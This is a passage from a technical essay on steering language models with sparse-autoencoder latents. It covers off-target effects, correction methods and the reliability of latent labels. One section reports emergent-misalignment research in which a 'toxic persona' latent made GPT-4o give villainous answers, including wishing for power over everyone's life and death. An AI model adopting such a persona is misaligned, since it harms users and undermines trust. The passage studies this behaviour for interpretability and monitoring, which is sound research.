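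Side effects may also depend on whether the model has been fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering mostly suppressed stereotyped behaviour in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. An aggregate score can hide this difference. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning concentrates the model's activations along fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If this is right, a latent could have larger off-target effects in a chat model than in the pretrained version, even with the same decoder direction.

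### Correcting a latent's direction

A latent's decoder direction is what the SAE needs to reconstruct the activations, which may not be the best direction for steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* describes a method, SAE-TS, that keeps the latent as the target but chooses a new direction. The method starts from a linear map that predicts how a steering vector x changes the SAE's latents:

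ŷ = xM + b

Here ŷ lists the predicted change in every latent, M has one column for each latent, and b holds the changes that the map predicts regardless of the steering vector. To steer towards latent j, the method takes column j of M, scales it to length one, and subtracts a scaled direction that represents the general changes held in b.

Subtracting b does a similar job to the control with random latents, except that it corrects the steering vector itself.

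A more obvious approach is to use the pseudoinverse of M, which gives approximate solutions to equations that have no exact one, to find the vector that moves the target latent and as little else as possible. Chalnev and colleagues found that this worked worse than SAE-TS on all nine of their steering goals. The best scores averaged 0.36 for SAE-TS and 0.12 for the pseudoinverse, and for the London goal they were 0.538 and 0.072. One likely reason is that the pseudoinverse depends on small entries in M that the researchers could only estimate roughly, and errors in those entries distort the result.

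This comparison doesn't show how much of a latent's off-target effect SAE-TS removes, because both columns use the learned map rather than the latent's own decoder direction, and the score doesn't count unintended changes in behaviour. The correction is also likely to be partial. The map predicts the same change in every context, but Hoang and colleagues found that a latent's effects on the output usually differ from one context to the next, so SAE-TS can remove only the side effects that are stable across contexts.

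Another approach is to steer with several latents. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL in which the researchers broke a steering vector into SAE latents and removed the ones that seemed unrelated to the target. This only sometimes improved steering.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose latents by how often they fire on two collections of text, one that shows the target behaviour and one that represents the starting point. The method adds latents one at a time, choosing whichever brings the predicted firing rates closest to the target's. It rejects a latent if the resulting vector would move the firing rates too far from those of a reference collection.

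In the test, a model wrote a question about a topic, and steering had to control which of seven types of question it wrote, such as one about causes or alternatives. A language model judged the question's type and gave it a score out of 5 for fluency and form. Morise reported the highest success rate that each method reached while keeping that score above 4.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 for Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, the combined latents beat a prompt on five of the seven question types.

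This design fixes the side effect and compares the on-target effects, which is fair for the one side effect it measures. The result differs from the AxBench finding that prompts do best, possibly because the aim was narrower. All seven targets were kinds of question, and the model's instructions already asked for a question. The limit on the side effect protects much less than it seems to, because the reference collection in the main experiment consisted of the question datasets themselves. It therefore discouraged the model from drifting away from writing questions, but not from losing other abilities.

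Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, combined latents to strengthen the on-target effect. When a large dictionary splits one concept into several latents, the usual ranking methods may find only some of them. The researchers therefore added the nearest neighbours of the highest-ranked latents, giving each neighbour a weight based on its similarity. They tested this with four existing selection methods on three tasks in two models. Across the 24 comparisons, the success rate rose by 1.4 percentage points on average and by at most 4.5 points.

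The gain came with little or no further loss of fluency, but adding the neighbours didn't restore the fluency already lost to steering. When the task was to change the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's text, the fluency score was 4.43 without steering, 3.98 with one of the existing sets of latents, and 3.95 after adding the neighbours. In the other comparisons, adding neighbours changed fluency by at most 0.04. The score is based on short sequences of words, so it could entirely miss a change in bias or factual accuracy.

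To test whether either kind of correction reduces effects like the rise in age bias, researchers would need to compare the plain latent and the corrected vector on the other eight BBQ categories, with both set to change gender bias by the same amount. A high steering score alone wouldn't show this, because a vector can become better at producing its target while changing just as many other behaviours.

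## What off-target effects show about a latent's label

An off-target effect is a mismatch between a latent's label and the results of steering with that latent, but the label isn't always wrong. Steering with Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" latent increased age bias, for example, and this has at least six possible explanations. Experiments can distinguish most of these because they lead to different predictions.

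### Six explanations and their tests

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong or incomplete | The latent also fires on texts about the off-target behaviour, or on something the two behaviours have in common | Write a new label from a wider sample of texts and check whether it predicts the effect |
| The label is right about what activates the latent but leaves out what the latent causes | The latent is inactive on texts about the off-target behaviour, but steering with it changes that behaviour and steering with most other latents doesn't | Describe the latent's effects on one set of prompts and use the description to predict its effects on another |
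| The decoder direction overlaps with others | The side effects match the labels of latents with similar directions | Remove the shared component and steer again |
| The model links the two concepts | Any method that changes the target also changes the other behaviour | Use a prompt with an equal on-target effect |
| The steered activation is so unusual that it disturbs everything | Random latents have similar effects at the same strength, and the effect fades under gentler steering | Steer with random latents at matched strength |
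| The result is noise | The effect shrinks or changes sign in a second run | Repeat the evaluation with new questions |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same latent. For example, if its direction overlaps with its neighbours' directions, steering will have effects that the label leaves out, even if the label describes the activating texts well. It makes sense to test for noise and general disturbance first, because an effect caused by either is not evidence about the label.

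Disturbance is easy to miss with the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these detected no breakdown at some settings where the variety of words in the output had fallen to a third of normal.

Overlap and association are the hardest pair to separate. A model that has often read about two concepts together may represent them in similar directions, so the overlap could itself be a result of the association. One possible test removes the overlap. Let d be the steered latent's decoder direction and e the other latent's, both of length one, and let c be their cosine. The corrected direction is

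d′ = (d − ce) / √(1 − c²)

With c = 0.3, adding 5d also moves the activations by 1.5 along e, while adding 5d′ doesn't move them along e. If the corrected direction still changes the target behaviour but no longer changes the other one, overlap was probably the cause. If it still changes both, the later layers probably connect the two concepts. If both effects weaken, the concepts share that component and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

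Overlap between decoder directions probably doesn't explain side effects in every model, since crowded decoder directions were the best predictor in only one of the four models Duan tested.

### The "gender bias awareness" latent

Noise is the least likely explanation for the rise in age bias, because the rise is more than three times the threshold of about 4 points estimated earlier for a result picked from a grid of that size.

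It is harder to rule out that steering disturbed the model in general. MMLU accuracy didn't drop much, but steering at least one other latent also changed age bias strongly, and the researchers didn't use an unrelated latent, such as the one for Asian food, as a baseline.

The model may also link gender bias with age bias. Anthropic's researchers didn't test prompts on this pair of biases. A fair comparison would need a prompt that raises gender bias by 10 points, as the latent did.

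Anthropic could test for overlap using the two latents among the 29 with labels about age. The test would measure the cosine similarity between the gender latent's direction and each age latent's direction, remove the shared component and steer again. Anthropic's post doesn't report these similarities.

The label may be incomplete if the latent covers generalisations about any group of people. Running the encoder on the age questions in BBQ would show whether the latent fires on them. If a broader label is right, steering should also increase bias in categories like nationality and religion, which is a second way to check.

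The remaining explanation is that the label correctly describes the texts that activate the latent but leaves out the effects of steering with it, as is probably the case for the rise in gender bias. This would be the best explanation for the age result if the latent were inactive on texts about age and if neither steering with unrelated latents nor prompting raised age bias as much. Without those measurements, the cause of the age result is unknown, although the label did fail to predict it.

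### Coffee, coffins and labels that name the wrong thing

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results of Templeton and colleagues' extraction and steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using open SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. One latent in layer 18 fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved in line with their labels.

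Other labels were wrong in ways the activating texts could have revealed. A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent with a label about Morocco fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and one with a label about exposure to hazards fired on photographic exposure. Turning down the exposure latent made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a passage about cameras.

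A better label would have predicted these effects. When the model avoids "coffin", the effect is off-target if the latent is labeled "references to coffee" but on-target if it is labeled "words containing coff". The off-target effect here comes from a bad label, and the latent behaves consistently. But Ronge and colleagues point out that the latent then represents a string of letters, whereas SAEs were meant to find human concepts.

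Labels were also a poor way to choose between similar latents. Five latents in layer 18 have labels that mention coffee or cafés. For each one, the researchers picked ten words or phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. After rescaling, the matching latent had the strongest response on only two of the five lists. Random guessing would get one right on average. Across all layers, more than 150 latents have labels that mention coffee. Three of these, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have identical labels but fired on different words and had different effects when steered.

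A latent may depend on context that its label doesn't mention. The latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it did fire after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Another latent, with a label about climate change, was active on 97% of tokens, so it probably tracks something far more general.

Steering was sensitive to the layer and the strength. Ronge and colleagues found that early layers tended to produce chaotic output and late layers had little effect, although they didn't measure this systematically. A latent about the health effects of coffee made the model choose coffee as its favourite drink at a coefficient of 5, but its first choice was hot tea at 6 and 8, and its grammar began to break down at 8. A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1,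 and to tennis only at 2. These coefficients multiply the latent's vector, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's steering factors.

Some of these off-target effects may be noise. The researchers fixed the random seed and show one 70-token completion per setting. When a model samples its words, any small change to its activations can change the answer, so the switch to soccer may have little to do with tennis. Sampling 50 completions at each coefficient would show whether the latent makes soccer more likely. The result for the "pigeons and airborne topics" latent is harder to dismiss. Without steering, the model named the hummingbird as an example of a bird, but at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10 it named the American robin. The latent may promote birds more generally, which would make its label incomplete.

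The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers looked for them and present selected examples. They argue that even a few easily found failures should cause concern in safety-critical uses.

### Accurate labels that leave out the effect

A label can also describe the activating texts well and still fail to predict the effect of steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give the example of a Gemma-2-2B latent that fires on the word "primary". Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". They distinguish latents that track patterns in the input from latents that push particular words into the output, and find that few do both. On the AxBench test, latents they selected for their effect on the output scored 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of the 9B model, about three times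 the scores Wu and colleagues had reported for SAE latents. But unselected latents scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the new experiment, so selection itself improved the score by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other.

Standard label scores don't reveal this gap and may even be misleading. According to Arad and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found a weak negative correlation between how well a label explains a latent's activations and how interpretable the latent's effects are.

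In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents whose activations look specific also have specific effects when used for steering. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and examined SAE latents and simple classifiers for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents were sensitive to only one of the properties, but steering with the best latent for one property often changed several others.

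The researchers controlled how often the properties occurred together in the SAEs' training data, but the language models were already trained and kept whatever associations they had learned. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate side effects caused by those associations from side effects caused by the steering itself. Still, a latent can easily pass a test of activation specificity and fail one of causal specificity.

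### Would labels based on outputs have predicted the known effects?

One solution is to base a latent's label on its effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two methods in which a language model writes the label from a list of tokens. VocabProj multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits and takes the tokens with the highest and lowest values. TokenChange clamps the latent while the model reads random passages and takes the tokens whose logits change most.

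In a test of labels, a judge model received three sets of texts, one written while steering with the latent and two while steering with random latents, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels from activating texts, 56.5% with labels from VocabProj and 54.9% with labels from TokenChange. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what activates a latent, and combinations of methods did best overall.

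The two kinds of label often differ. The researchers compared them by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both kinds of test. The labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For another 23, they described different aspects of the latent and made more sense together. One such latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 23, the output label was a more general version of the other label.

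Output labels would probably have predicted the coffin effect, because a list of tokens the latent promotes would likely include parts of both "coffee" and "coffin". The latent is also in a late layer, where VocabProj works best.

They would probably not have predicted the rise in age bias. A list of tokens for the gender latent might contain "she", "he" and the names of jobs, but it wouldn't show which person the model will blame in a question about an old and a young employee. TokenChange averages over 32 random passages, so an effect that occurs only in questions about age would barely change the average. Even a label that named the right topic could fail to show whether bias would rise or fall, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between concepts that a latent promotes and those it suppresses.

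Losses of ability are even harder to predict from the promoted tokens. For the refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, these might include "sorry" and "cannot", but a reader couldn't tell from them that steering would make the model give wrong answers to school maths problems. The judge's test doesn't reveal such losses either, because a label can omit side effects and still pass if it describes the most visible effect well enough for the judge to tell the steered text from two others.

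Output labels are therefore most useful for finding a latent that will produce a given kind of text. To predict how steering will change age bias or maths ability, researchers still need to measure those effects, at least for a sample of latents.

### The "toxic persona" latent

In one case, researchers were looking for an effect much wider than the range of texts that activate the latent. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to investigate why.

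Researchers at OpenAI ran the model on 44 questions before and after training it on bad code or bad advice. Out of 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and steered the original model with each one at the same strength. They then tested the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers at a range of strengths, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. They interpreted the latents with the strongest effects only after steering.

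The latent that increased misalignment the most fires on toxic speech, especially quotes from morally questionable characters. When the researchers steered with it, the model answered ordinary questions like a comic-book villain. For example, when a user offered it one wish, it asked for power over everyone's life and death. Turning the latent down reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad data.

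The activating texts alone suggest a label such as "toxic speech", which would make the wish for power off-target. Wang and colleagues chose "toxic persona" because they also considered the steered answers, the tokens that the latent promotes, and its strong response to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a character. This wider label makes the same answer on-target. They suggest that the model learns such characters from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice then strengthens a character who gives that kind of advice, along with the character's other behaviour.

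Several results make it unlikely that steering caused these effects by disturbing the model. Steering with this latent led to more recommendations of illegal actions but not more factual errors, which a general breakdown would probably have increased. The latent's activation also rose without any steering in all the misaligned models the researchers examined. Steering towards the latent also made the original model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data, which could explain why training strengthened the latent.

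The most likely explanation is that the model associates this way of speaking with a wider range of behaviour. If so, the latent's side effects are a clue to how the model works. But the researchers selected this latent because it causes broad misalignment, so it doesn't show how widely a typical latent affects behaviour. It also doesn't fully explain how the misaligned models behave, since no single latent produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of those models.

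### Do off-target effects undermine labels?

Ronge and colleagues think off-target effects matter when judging a latent's label, at least if the label is meant to explain how a model works. Their definition of representing a concept requires both the right activations and the right effects, so a label that predicts only activations meets only one of the two requirements.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on what a latent represents and more on testing what it does. They compare this to testing a drug, which doesn't require understanding every pathway in the body but does require evidence of benefits and side effects in many kinds of patients. They also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that an estimate of each latent's contribution based on its decoder direction matched the effect of ablating the latent much better than its activation did.

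On the other view, a label written from activating texts describes only what the latent detects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent's encoder vector may be easy to interpret when its decoder direction isn't, and vice versa. An off-target effect then shows that the label should also describe the latent's effects, but doesn't make the existing description false. Anthropic similarly concluded that there is no inherent reason for the texts that activate a latent to match its effect on outputs.

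This view suits people who use latents only as detectors. Wang and colleagues found that the persona latent became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Someone monitoring for that warning sign needs to know what activates the latent, and the off-target effects of steering with it wouldn't matter to them.

The evidence supports the second view of what labels mean, but adding a second part to a label doesn't solve every problem. The coffee label was wrong about detection too. The part about effects may also be hard to keep short. Hoang and colleagues found that few latents have the same effect in every context, and steering strength can reverse an effect. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen experiments, the model said it was only an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Turning up a latent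 labeled "AI self-disclaimer" eventually reduced this to 0%. A description of that latent's effects would have to include the steering strength and the prompts used.

The second part of the label would also need to cover all three of Goyal and Daumé's kinds of specificity (general, control and robust), not only the most obvious change in the output. It would then look more like a list of side effects than a short phrase.

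Researchers could test how well the two kinds of label predict off-target effects. One group of judges would see only the usual labels for Anthropic's 29 latents, and another would also see descriptions of the latents' effects on separate prompts. Both groups would predict whether each of the 261 bias scores rises, falls or stays the same. Researchers should also compare both groups with predictions based only on the average change in each category, because some categories, such as age, may respond to almost any latent. If the second group did no better than those averages, the extra descriptions would be of little use for predicting off-target effects.
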